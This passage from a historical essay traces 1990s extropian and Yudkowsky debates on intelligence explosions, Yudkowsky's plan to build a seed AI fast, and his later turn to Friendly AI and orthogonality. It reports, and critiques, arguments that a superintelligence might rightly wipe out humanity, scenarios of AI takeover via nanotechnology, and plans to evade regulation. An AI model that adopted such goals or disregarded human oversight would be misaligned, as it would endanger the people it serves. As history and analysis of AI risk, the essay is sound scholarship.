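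The extropians embraced Moravec's ideas immediately. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, shows that More reviewed Moravec's book in the second issue, while still using the name O'Connor. More later included it in a list of ten books to read first. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Moravec gave the keynote at the institute's first conference, held in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans.

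Parents who are glad to see their children surpass them usually expect the children to care about some of the same things, but a machine could inherit all our science without caring about anything we care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in extropian discussions, said in 1998 that a superintelligence might have no purpose except turning the matter of the universe into park benches. He wasn't very worried, because he couldn't see why anyone would build one like that. He expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake.

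### How fast would it be?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for *Extropy*, collected comments on Vinge's essay, and that September members of the mailing list argued about it for two weeks. Hanson doubted that smarter minds would cause an explosion. If better thinking halves the cost of designing a product, he argued, the economy gets a single boost and may then grow no faster than before. He pointed out that computers had been making engineers more productive for decades while chips kept improving at the same rate, because the design problems had become harder too.

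Max More sided with the skeptics. He wrote that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected a surge rather than a Singularity, and thought that large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

Finney replied to Hanson that computers had so far done too little of the world's thinking to show what they could do. He said they might do most of it in a few decades, and later thousands or millions of times as much as humans. Hanson answered that even if computing power dominated the economy and kept growing at its usual pace, the economy would double perhaps every two years. He thought that would be astonishing by historical standards but would give people some time to adjust. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected the Singularity to follow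 between an hour and a year after someone created an AI with better-than-human scientific ability.

When Hanson pressed him, Vinge ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up trying to get a more specific claim from him and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhuman minds. In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) called a "hard takeoff", one that might take less than 100 hours, "a Very Bad Thing", but found many reasons for hope if the change took years.

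More's politics depended on change being gradual. He wanted many people to try different things so that others could copy the successes and avoid the failures. This works if mistakes are small and there is time to notice them. If the decisive step took a weekend, people would have no chance to learn from a mistake and try again, and hurrying toward that step would be much harder to defend.

### Extropians and the CCRU

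Damien Sullivan, one of the skeptics on the list, argued that superhuman intelligence already existed. He said that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but a company can build one, and a market can assemble and dissolve such companies as needed. Land had been making a similar claim about capital. Both groups believed that markets discover things no planner could, and both expected machines to surpass human intelligence.

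More and Land disagreed about what the market was for. More wanted to privatize the oceans and the air so that owners would have a reason to charge polluters, which would keep the planet clean for people who planned to live for centuries. Land thought people were only temporarily useful to capital. More would have seen "Meltdown", where Land describes human security "lurching into crisis", as the kind of gloom he wanted to get rid of. McClellan reports that More didn't care for William Gibson, the CCRU's favorite novelist, because he found Gibson's books too downbeat and too full of lowlifes.

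More also wanted to strengthen the individual self, whereas Land wanted it to dissolve. In an interview for Internet and Comms Today's *Virtual Futures ’95* (1995), Land said that the interesting questions arise "when we don't know where we begin or where we stop". More preferred "empiricism to mysticism", whereas Land spoke at the same conference in the dark, over techno music so loud that the reporter caught only an occasional phrase. Vinge was closer than More to Land's view of the self, because he thought that minds able to copy and merge parts of themselves would undermine the idea of a separate ego.

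Virtual Futures '95, the conference where Land spoke, would have been a natural place for the two groups to meet. The Warwick philosophy department hosted it in May 1995, and the topics included nanotechnology, a favorite extropian subject. *Renegade Academia* (Reynolds 2009) reports that the CCRU dates its own beginning to that October. Land said in Times Higher Education's *Cyber seers* that a very large proportion of the people his department read on its courses had come to the conference. It had nearly a hundred speakers, but neither the report in Internet and Comms Today nor the organizers' recollections on the Virtual Futures website mentions any extropians.

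In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the extropian Alexander Chislenko advised readers to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of themselves as processes. This resembles Land's view of the self. But Chislenko worked on software agents, which people can copy, combine and take apart, and he could have reached his view through that work.

No known text from the 1990s shows either group discussing the other's writing. This is only weak evidence that nobody on the extropian list had read Land, because the list carried so many messages that a passing reference to him could easily have gone unnoticed.

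## Yudkowsky's plan to build superintelligence quickly, 1996–2000

### "Staring into the Singularity"

Vinge believed that nobody could stop the Singularity and would have liked it to be further off, whereas Yudkowsky wanted it sooner and feared it might never come. Yudkowsky announced *Staring into the Singularity* to the extropian list in November 1996, recommending it to "all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". He wanted to convince them that beings smarter than humans would be utterly incomprehensible, and that it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. The page's Interim Meaning of Life was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He called it interim because he expected a superintelligence to work out the permanent one.

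The other page he announced that day was a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology, so he was then interested in smarter people as well as smarter machines. But the essay's best-known argument is about machines. In a later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) starts from the rule of thumb that computing speeds double every two years and asks what happens "when computer-based AIs are doing the research".

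Suppose that AIs as capable as human engineers take over the work of designing chips. Their first doubling takes two years, as before. But the AIs run on the chips they design, so they now think twice as fast and do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The third doubling takes them six months and the fourth takes three. The total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

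The AIs finish their tenth doubling about a day and a half before the four years are up, when they think a thousand times as fast as they did at the start. They finish the twentieth with two minutes left. They speed up because they run on their own inventions. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985. The gaps between Land's dates in "Meltdown" also halve at each step, but Land didn't explain why they should halve exactly.

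The sum is four years only if designing chips takes nothing but thought. If each new generation also needs a fixed three months in a factory, computer speed eventually doubles about every three months. It never becomes infinite, but computers would still get sixteen times faster every year, compared with about 1.4 times under the old rule.

There is no explosion if each doubling takes twice as much thought as the one before. The AIs also think twice as fast each time, so the two effects cancel and each doubling still takes two years. Hanson made much the same objection to Vinge in 1998.

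Yudkowsky used the computing speeds of the day and an estimate of the brain's processing power to calculate that hardware would match the brain in 2021, and he added that he'd like to do it sooner. In 2023 the programmer George Hotz put the essay on a list of five links that had shaped how he thinks.

### From faster chips to a seed AI

By 1998 Yudkowsky was more interested in better programs than in faster chips. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", describes a "seed AI", his term for an AI that starts below human level and improves by redesigning itself. He thought its progress would depend on three quantities: power, the computing hardware it has; efficiency, how much intelligence it gets out of that hardware; and intelligence, which lets it rewrite its own code to be more efficient. As with any intelligence explosion, whether the AI takes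 off or stalls depends on whether its gains hold up from one round to the next.

Max More had doubted that an AI that reached human-level intelligence would quickly surpass it. Yudkowsky himself found a good argument for More's view, which was that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, so perhaps minds tend to get stuck at that level. But he answered that humans can't rewire their own brains, so the human level is poor evidence about where a program that rewrites itself would get stuck.

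He also thought that a machine with every human ability would already be far ahead of humans. His example was the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue the year before. With Deep Blue in his head, Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, pause for a fraction of a second while it examined a million moves, and then carry on thinking like Kasparov. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might stall near the human level for lack of hardware, but guessed this could last ten years at most.

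In September 1998, Yudkowsky told the extropian mailing list that he could build an AI with better-than-human scientific ability within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project.

He still held that nobody could understand such a mind. In late 1996 he had been telling the list that "Powers", Vinge's word for superhuman minds, would think in terms that human brains could not grasp. Damien Sullivan objected that a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any computation, one step at a time. Yudkowsky answered that following the steps isn't understanding, since someone might train a dog to push the symbols around. He argued that a brain has about $10^{14}$ connections, so it can't hold a picture of a program with $10^{18}$ states.

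That is a good reply to Sullivan, but it created a problem for Yudkowsky. If nobody can understand a superintelligence, it is hard to see how anyone could know that its goals would be good.

### Why a superintelligence would be good

At first he relied on intuition. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, his September 1998 post, he recalled being sure that "the Powers will be ethical" and assuming he would therefore survive and become a Power himself. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he now thought an ethical superintelligence might take people apart for their atoms if efficiency required it.

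Meanwhile, he had looked for a proof that building a superintelligence was right. He later reconstructed his argument from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay for *Overcoming Bias*, and parts of it appear in *Singularity Analysis*. He began by asking whether life has any meaning, and answered that he didn't know. If it has none, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero and no choice is better than any other.

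Yudkowsky concluded that people should act as if life had a meaning, even though they didn't know what it was. He reasoned that if nothing matters, building a superintelligence has the same value as not building it, so that possibility can't affect the decision. Even someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that nothing matters should therefore decide based on the other 10 percent. Philosophers had been arguing about the meaning of life for 2,500 years, which suggested to him that the problem was too hard for humans, so he wanted to build a mind that could solve it.

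The young Yudkowsky had an answer to the fear that a superintelligence would kill everybody. If killing everybody was the right thing to do, he argued, nobody should stop the superintelligence from doing it, and if there was no right thing to do, building the superintelligence was no worse than anything else.

Yudkowsky also needed to show that a superintelligence would act on the truth about morality once it had found it. He argued that "questions of morality are questions of truth" and that truths survive an increase in intelligence better than falsehoods do. A seed AI would reexamine its goals every time it rewrote itself. If it dropped a goal that a programmer had simply put there, nothing would bring that goal back, but it could always recover a goal with a sound reason behind it by working out the reason again. He gave an 85 percent chance that beyond some level of intelligence the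 rational goals were certain to prevail. He expected the same of people who became superintelligent, and he accused people of wishful thinking if they looked forward to eating chocolate after the Singularity.

He thought human survival depended mainly on whether the superintelligence needed atoms and whether it valued humans. If it needed atoms and didn't value humans, "we're dead". If it valued them, it might turn them into superintelligences or leave them alone until they grew up. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides, which changed from month to month, and concluded that he had no idea what would happen.

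Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities of these outcomes were anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. He argued that humanity was certain to die out within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it was "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". He was prepared to side with a greater mind over humanity if he had to choose.

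Yudkowsky was right to drop from his proof the possibility that every outcome is equally good, since it can't favor one choice over another. But he considered only two cases, one in which values bind every possible mind and one in which there are no values. Things might instead matter to people without mattering to every mind. A mother has a reason to save her child, and a machine could understand that reason and predict exactly what she would do without having any reason to help her. If values are like this, a superintelligence could know everything about what matters and still wipe out humanity. That would be a disaster by human standards, so the argument that nothing is lost would fail. Yudkowsky later recognized that he had unknowingly assumed that what people call "right" is whatever would compel any mind to act.

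The claim about stable goals has a similar weakness. Bostrom's imaginary machine, whose only goal is to make park benches, would have no reason to drop that goal after reexamining it. It would judge the change by its present goal, and dropping that goal would lead to fewer benches.

### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky on the extropian list in December 1998. Yudkowsky had been arguing that if something really is the moral thing to do, a superintelligence will follow the reasoning that shows it. In a reply on December 6 that quoted Bostrom at length, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that if morality didn't bind such minds, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it".

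Bostrom answered that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognize what is good, but he thought its actions would depend on how much weight it gave to morality, just as a swindler may know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. He therefore wanted designers to give superintelligences strong moral drives, tied to a moral system that puts great value on human survival.

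Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that an AI able to recognize good and bad for itself might find that they conflicted with the values its designers had given it. It might then try to remove the source of the conflict, and he said he would prefer to be in another galaxy when it did. He also challenged Bostrom to define "human". An AI ordered to preserve humans, but given too rigid a definition of them, might keep people alive forever, screaming, and forbid them to change even to relieve their boredom. He said he would prefer a quick death.

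Yudkowsky's general argument behind these examples was that if an AI looks for correct answers, its designers' mistakes should cancel out, much as an arithmetic error disappears when somebody checks the sum. But if the AI only pursues the values they gave it, their mistakes may grow as it gets smarter. He estimated a 1 percent chance that built-in restrictions could produce a paradise where the alternative was extermination. People who enhanced their own intelligence would need the same restrictions, and he thought that having to make those restrictions last would reduce the chance to one in ten thousand.

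Bostrom also wanted to ensure that superintelligences would be kind to humans and let them upload their minds, whether or not morality required it. Yudkowsky replied that ensuring this would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He presumably thought that building a machine to favor humans, even if morality in fact required something else, would mean building it to do evil.

Bostrom warned that superintelligences might not be moral if people built them in the wrong way, and Yudkowsky answered, "I hope not." Yudkowsky was right that it is very hard to write down everything people value. That is a problem for Bostrom's remedy, but it doesn't answer his point that a mind can know what is right and not care. Even an AI that seeks correct moral answers needs one motive to seek them and another to act on them. Its designers have to supply both, and they could get either wrong.

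They also disagreed about delay. Bostrom accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb at most, and thought people should take as many precautions before the Singularity as they had time for. Yudkowsky said that delay always did harm, though circumstances could affect how much. He asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. In asking this, he assumed that the smarter mind would be on our side, but we would not benefit from a smarter opponent.

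He also compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though somebody might get run over trying to slow it down. That is hard to reconcile with what he had told Tim Freeman two years earlier, that if the Singularity hadn't come by 2035, it never would.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's second reason for speed was nanotechnology. Bostrom had said that the case for haste depended partly on the state of this technology. Nanotechnology in Drexler's sense means building things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines, some of which could also copy themselves. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He worried less about "grey goo", an accident in which such machines multiply out of control, than about "nanowar", their large-scale use by armies.

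Yudkowsky thought the world had avoided nuclear war because nuclear weapons have built-in limitations, and that nanoweapons would lack them. For example, a country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to process it, while a weapon that copies itself might need only ordinary matter. He expected powerful organizations to race for the military uses, keep the technology from everyone else, and immediately use it for blackmail or attack. He admitted he found the details hard to picture and couldn't find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, but he still thought it might destroy all life in the solar system.

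To compare deadlines, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough interfered.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| AI | 2020 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

Drexler had predicted nanotechnology for 2015 in a 1995 interview. Yudkowsky first gave it even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved the date earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. By his estimate, AI was therefore about ten years behind nanotechnology. He thought money and programmers could close that gap, so he set a target of 2010 for the Singularity and said 2005 would be better. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to speed up than AI, and he thought nobody could close that gap.

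Some people preferred to reach the Singularity by uploading, hoping that minds that began as human would be nicer. Yudkowsky doubted that uploading would make a difference. He argued that even people who believed it would shouldn't sabotage work on AI, because a fight between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

Yudkowsky wanted designs for survival stations in space to be ready in case nanotechnology came first, so that some part of humanity could live through a war. He also suggested storing knowledge of AI in Australia, which he thought had a good chance of surviving a nuclear war, so that the survivors could try again.

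By 2010 nobody had built a nanoweapon or a superintelligence. The mistake matters because the case for hurrying depended on the predicted dates. If nanotechnology had been fifty years away, Bostrom's precautions would have done very little harm.

Even if superintelligence came first, Yudkowsky's plan had it developing nanotechnology, probably within days. A machine would then control the technology before any army did, which is safer only if the machine is well disposed toward people. His second reason for speed therefore depended on the first. If a superintelligence could be both brilliant and indifferent to people, they could die whichever technology came first.

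### *The Plan to Singularity*

Yudkowsky said he had the idea for the plan in the early hours of April 28, 1999, when he thought he saw a complete path from a new programming language to the Singularity. He worked backward from a seed AI and asked at each step what had to exist first.

Yudkowsky believed that no single project could afford to build a mind, so he wanted an industry to do most of the work. Its modest first products, which he called "mundane AI", would find bugs and make software cheaper to write. By his figures, half of all American capital spending went to information technology, so companies would have a strong reason to use and improve these tools. The core code would be open source, so anyone could read, use and change it, as volunteers already did with the Linux operating system. Computers around the world would share what their AIs had learned.

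The next important step was an AI that understood programs well enough to rewrite them, including its own code. A central team would develop it into a seed AI and quietly run it on rented supercomputers. Once it became superintelligent, it would use a small laboratory in the Institute's basement to develop nanotechnology, then release enough "tiny guardians" to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. About 150,000 people die every day, and Yudkowsky expected the deaths to stop. He admitted that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was "a touch unrealistic", since he allowed four years for AI tools to gain a substantial number of users and six more for everything else.

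Yudkowsky planned to raise the money mainly from Silicon Valley. He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to get started and that between $100 million and $1 billion would definitely be enough to reach the Singularity. He hoped to become the favorite charity of "every technomillionaire", and wrote that if Marc Andreessen gave him ten million dollars, he should set up a ten-million-dollar institute as fast as possible. Andreessen, then famous for the Netscape browser, became e/acc's best-known supporter more than twenty years later. Yudkowsky didn't want venture capital, because he was trying to bring about "the end of the human condition" and investors would expect a profit and insist on keeping the code private.

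He expected some people to object, and wanted his side to be ready to fight any regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States, but that lesser laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. He proposed keeping copies of the work in several countries and being prepared to let programmers contribute anonymously in encrypted form. He also hoped the threat to leave would make legislators hesitate to pass a ban. Like Vinge, he thought prohibition was worse than useless: "Attempting to suppress a technology only inflicts more damage."

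Yudkowsky would have preferred the public not to notice the project. He described the easiest path as one with rich supporters, willing programmers, no interference from politicians, and opponents of technology who were busy worrying about something else. He didn't think this would happen, since somebody was bound to spread the word. He ruled out lying to readers, and said that an introductory article could leave out the most shocking parts only if someone who later learned the whole story would not feel deceived.

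He was equally reluctant to let anyone vote on how the final AI should work. He asked who should decide and answered, "Well, me, of course", before settling on whoever knew the most about the AI. He feared that board members who had liked the Singularity in theory would lose their nerve when it was about to happen, or demand unworkable safety rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He didn't trust a government or a worldwide vote with the decision either, because he considered it an engineering question. Treating it as one makes sense if morality is a set of facts that a good enough machine can discover. Otherwise, everyone has a stake in whether an AI should protect human beings, and knowing how the program works doesn't entitle anyone to decide for the rest.

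In one respect Yudkowsky was more cautious than other accelerationists. He thought economies and people could adapt only so fast, and he didn't want to speed up uses of AI that would raise productivity sharply enough to cause mass unemployment. In the short term he preferred "stabilizing" uses, such as programs that teach children mathematics. He didn't oppose such changes in the long run, and he repeated his father's joke that a modern government would have outlawed Ford's cars to protect the saddle industry. But he agreed with Dan Clemmensen, another Singularitarian, that any social upheaval would probably delay the Singularity. Unlike Marx, who had wanted free trade to sharpen social conflict, Yudkowsky wanted society to stay calm until the AI was ready.

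### Weighing one future against another

In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky explained navigation, his term for the skill of choosing between possible futures. He argued that an action's importance depends on how far it shifts the probabilities and how much better one future is than another. His example compares two actions. The last column contains the remaining probability.

| | Nanowar | Singularity | Anything else |
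|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

Yudkowsky gave no values for these outcomes and didn't say which action was better. He also said that he had never used the arithmetic himself, because rough comparisons were usually enough. The values that follow are therefore additions for illustration. Let nanowar be worth 0, the Singularity 1, and anything else $s$. Then

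$$\text{Action 1} = 0.50 + 0.20s, \qquad \text{Action 2} = 0.45 + 0.35s,$$

and Action 2 is better when $0.15s$ is greater than $0.05$, or in other words when $s$ is greater than $1/3$. Action 2 gives up five points of Singularity to avoid ten points of nanowar. People who think that ordinary life is worth more than a third as much as the Singularity should accept that trade.

Yudkowsky, however, didn't think ordinary life could last. He wrote that "it ends either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". On this view, "anything else" only postpones the choice between war and Singularity, and $s$ is the chance that the postponed choice turns out well. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, so he would have put $s$ low. If $s$ is below a third, the action with the greater risk of war is better.

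The example also helps explain why the danger of the Singularity made so little difference to him. Suppose the Singularity has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and so is worth only 0.5. Someone who thinks ordinary life can continue should now be more cautious, and choose Action 2 whenever $s$ is above a sixth. But if everything ends in either war or the Singularity, the danger also halves the value of postponing the choice. It therefore cancels out, and Action 2 is still better only if the postponed choice has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in the Singularity.

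This cancellation works only if waiting doesn't make the Singularity safer, which Bostrom had disputed. If precautions taken during the wait raised the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 80 percent, Action 2 would need only about a one-in-five chance.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky used the word "Singularitarian" for someone who worked to bring about the Singularity, and in 2000 he wrote a set of "Singularitarian Principles". Unlike the extropians, with their long list of values, Singularitarians were united by a single goal. In the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that taking the Singularity seriously was 90 percent of being a Singularitarian. He wanted such people in charge of the main projects, so that nobody would get cold feet at the end. But he warned them against feeling superior to other volunteers, since being a Singularitarian "doesn't mean you're any good as a coder".

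Yudkowsky was extremely reluctant to found the Institute himself. He said he lacked the personality for it and wanted to work on the AI, so he used the plan to advertise for someone with energy, charisma and a talent for organizing. He also wanted the Institute to publish its accounts and salaries, and to let the staff leave with the code if the board interfered with their work.

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, was founded in July 2000, and Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that much of it was now obsolete. He had come to think that a small private team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had expected. The Institute might therefore not need an AI industry, and it no longer planned to develop its AI as open source. He kept the original plan in reserve in case the problem proved harder than he hoped. The Institute's stated purpose was to create a "friendly,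 self-improving" AI, although less than two years earlier Yudkowsky had told Bostrom that it would be immoral to make sure a superintelligence was kind to humans.

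## Why Yudkowsky turned against speed, 2000 to the present

Yudkowsky gave up his plan in stages between about 1997 and 2003. In the fall of 2008 he described the change in a series of essays for *Overcoming Bias*, now collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. They are the fullest account of it, but he wrote them years after the events, and he wanted to teach readers how people fool themselves. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he warns that memory is fallible and adds, "Don't ask me to read my old writings; that's too much pain." Many of those writings survive, and they don't always match what he remembered.

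### Two early doubts

At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to people who predicted famine and exhausted resources. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls that he grew up dividing the world into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination, anesthesia and steam engines. When someone said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed they were either seeking approval or trying to get the technology banned.

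Yudkowsky says this attitude first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Other enthusiasts claimed that defending against nanoweapons would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb, and that people couldn't even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. By the end of the argument, he says, he had noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth might die out. But he didn't reconsider his earlier conclusions. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so he carried on at full speed, "now, with a different reason".

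Yudkowsky's 1996 exchange with Tim Freeman complicates this account, because he was already in a hurry then for fear that civilization would collapse. The nanotechnology argument may have given him a specific danger to worry about and shifted his concern from collapse to extinction.

Yudkowsky's next doubt came in 2000, when he believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was, so nobody could have a good reason to fight over it. He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that it then occurred to him that some people might want an AI to do certain things, "such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless". Even if nothing was right, and respecting their wishes therefore wasn't right either, these people would have a motive to back a rival project that promised to spare them. He hated the idea of a fight over the Singularity. He also didn't want Brian Atkins,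 who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die, to regret helping him.

He therefore started to design a fallback morality, in case superintelligences didn't find one for themselves. He thought of it as patching a small hole. But for the first time he had to work out how a programmer would put values into a machine, and he credits this practice, not his reasons for starting it, with everything he understood later.

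Yudkowsky presents the doubt as his own and doesn't mention Bostrom in the essay, but Bostrom had pressed him on much the same concern in December 1998. Yudkowsky may have forgotten the exchange by 2008, or it may have influenced him without his noticing.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

On June 15, 2001, the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length attempt to solve the problem. It used "Friendly AI" for an AI that benefits humans and doesn't harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness and the love of power evolved in humans and wouldn't appear in a machine by themselves, so designers could make kindness the AI's own goal instead of restraining it with unbreakable rules. The AI would treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence that might be mistaken, so it could discover and correct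 their errors as it developed.

This design kept the main point he had made against Bostrom, that an AI should be able to correct its designers' mistakes. But he no longer relied on the AI to find morality without help. The AI had to start with a good enough idea of kindness, because an AI with a bad standard would judge its own corrections by that standard.

Yudkowsky expected that making an AI Friendly would add little work. He guessed that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI. He also saw no good reason why a working Friendly AI should not race to superintelligence at maximum speed.

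Yudkowsky also had a new argument against delay. Faster computers reduce the insight needed to build an AI, but not the insight needed to make it Friendly. At first, only a brilliant team can build an AI, and such a team can probably work out Friendliness too. Decades later, any good hacker might be able to build one with no idea how to make it safe. He concluded that the best time to build a Friendly AI was soon after computers became fast enough.

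That is a good reason not to delay research on Friendliness, but a weaker reason not to delay AI, because researchers could use the extra years to work on Friendliness. Yudkowsky expected to improve his theory "with time and experience".

In the final part he compared three policies. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that humanity relinquish dangerous technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that humanity isn't united enough to make such a decision. If most governments banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of small groups, and finally of a lone hacker. He wanted people to get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, as a test, before they proposed turning it away from computing.

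Yudkowsky thought people favored relinquishment because they would rather try to avoid risk entirely than choose the smaller of two risks. Suppose one policy has a 5 percent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 percent chance of leading to a 90 percent risk of extinction, while another always carries a 20 percent risk. The first sounds better to anyone who finds every such risk equally unacceptable, but its total risk is 0.95 × 90 percent, or about 86 percent.

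Yudkowsky opposed regulation too. He expected Congress to demand "unbreakable" safety rules because they sound reassuring, and he didn't see how a court could check whether an AI was Friendly. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write well-organized code, which would mostly produce code that merely looks organized. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers to run the most advanced projects. He also disliked the principle "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others", which fails when more than one person follows it.

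Yudkowsky recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that should come first and speeding it up. He was still an accelerationist in 2001, though he now wanted to accelerate only one kind of AI.

### The break

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the full break to late 2002. He had come to think of an AI as an optimizer, a system that steers the world toward whatever outcomes rank highest by its own measure. With this in mind, he reconsidered the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, as far as the proposal made sense at all, the AI would have killed him and everyone else. He decided to stop trying to build an AI and to admit that he didn't know how.

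Yudkowsky gives two reasons for not having stopped in 2001. AI researchers respected people who had code or were ready to write some, and he didn't want to tell them he wasn't ready. He also hadn't felt, on a gut level, that "Nature was allowed to kill me". *Creating Friendly AI* supports the second reason. In it he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that nobody could eliminate the risk, yet he planned for safety to be a minor part of the work.

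Before the break, Yudkowsky had compared his project with its rivals. If somebody was going to build a superintelligence, it seemed better for the most careful team to do it first. He now thought this comparison had distracted him from the problem itself, because the most careful team could still fall short of what the problem required.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky would lose the race and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky answered that safety wasn't a separate part that could be added later: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, told Legg that there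 was no point in arriving sooner unless the plan led somewhere good.

Nesov was right, but refusing to race doesn't save anyone if a less careful team wins. So Yudkowsky had to either solve the safety problem before others built the AI or stop them from building it. He spent most of the next two decades on the first approach and has since turned to the second.

A post Yudkowsky wrote on December 9, 2002, which another commenter quotes, suggests that the break was less clean than he remembered. He said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and offered to contribute ideas if somebody put up at least $100 million a year. But he still felt short of time, writing that humanity wasn't paying enough attention and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". As the commenter pointed out, it's unclear whether he wrote this before or after he decided to stop.

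### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a mind pursues for its own sake. For example, a chess program looks ahead to see where each move leads, then picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning. If a programmer changes the last step so that the program picks the move with the worst chance of winning, it still looks ahead just as well.

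Yudkowsky's 1997 argument assumed the opposite, that a superintelligence which discovers what is right will do it. The thesis removes this assumption, much as Bostrom had tried to do in 1998. Without that assumption, a superintelligence killing everyone would not be evidence that killing everyone was right.

Some philosophers would defend the old assumption by arguing that any mind that truly understands why cruelty is wrong must feel some pull against it. But a machine that can predict and outplan us is dangerous whether or not it has moral understanding in this sense. Nick Land attacks the thesis on different grounds.

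The word "almost" allows for exceptions. A very simple program can't pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a mind whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't imply that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous. That conclusion also requires that good goals are hard to build in and that most other goals would lead a powerful machine to harm us. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions a standard example in which people ask an AI to prove a mathematical conjecture and it turns the solar system into computers to work on the proof. In 2001 this didn't worry Yudkowsky much, because he hoped to build an AI that understood as well as we do why that would be unfriendly. By 2008 he was stressing how few possible designs would turn out well.

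### What waiting is worth

The example from *The Plan to Singularity* shows how this loss of confidence changes the advice. Compared with Action 1, Action 2 made nanowar ten points less likely and the Singularity five points less likely. Let $q$ be the chance that a Singularity is good, and count a bad one as 0, the same as nanowar. If anything else is worth $s$, then

$$\text{Action 1} = 0.50q + 0.20s, \qquad \text{Action 2} = 0.45q + 0.35s,$$

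and Action 2 is better when $s > q/3$. Suppose $s$ is 0.2. Someone who gives the Singularity a 90 percent chance of going well should choose Action 1, because 0.2 is below 0.3. If that chance drops to 30 percent, the threshold falls to 0.1 and Action 2 is better.

But Yudkowsky thought "anything else" only postponed the choice. Let $p$ be the chance that the postponed choice ends in a Singularity, and $r$ the chance that this later Singularity is good. Action 2 is then better when $pr > q/3$. If waiting leaves $r$ equal to $q$, the danger cancels out, as before.

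To favor caution, he therefore also had to believe people could use the time to make a good outcome more likely. In 2001 he believed nearly the opposite, because he expected faster computers to put AI in the hands of less careful people. After 2002 he thought nobody yet knew how to build a safe superintelligence, which made $q$ tiny. If $q$ is 2 percent and further research could raise it to 40 percent, Action 2 is better as long as $p$ is above about 2 percent.

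Waiting has a price, though, and Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to calculate it. He estimated that our supercluster of galaxies contains $10^{13}$ stars and that the energy of each could power $10^{42}$ computer operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes $10^{17}$, there would be room for

$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

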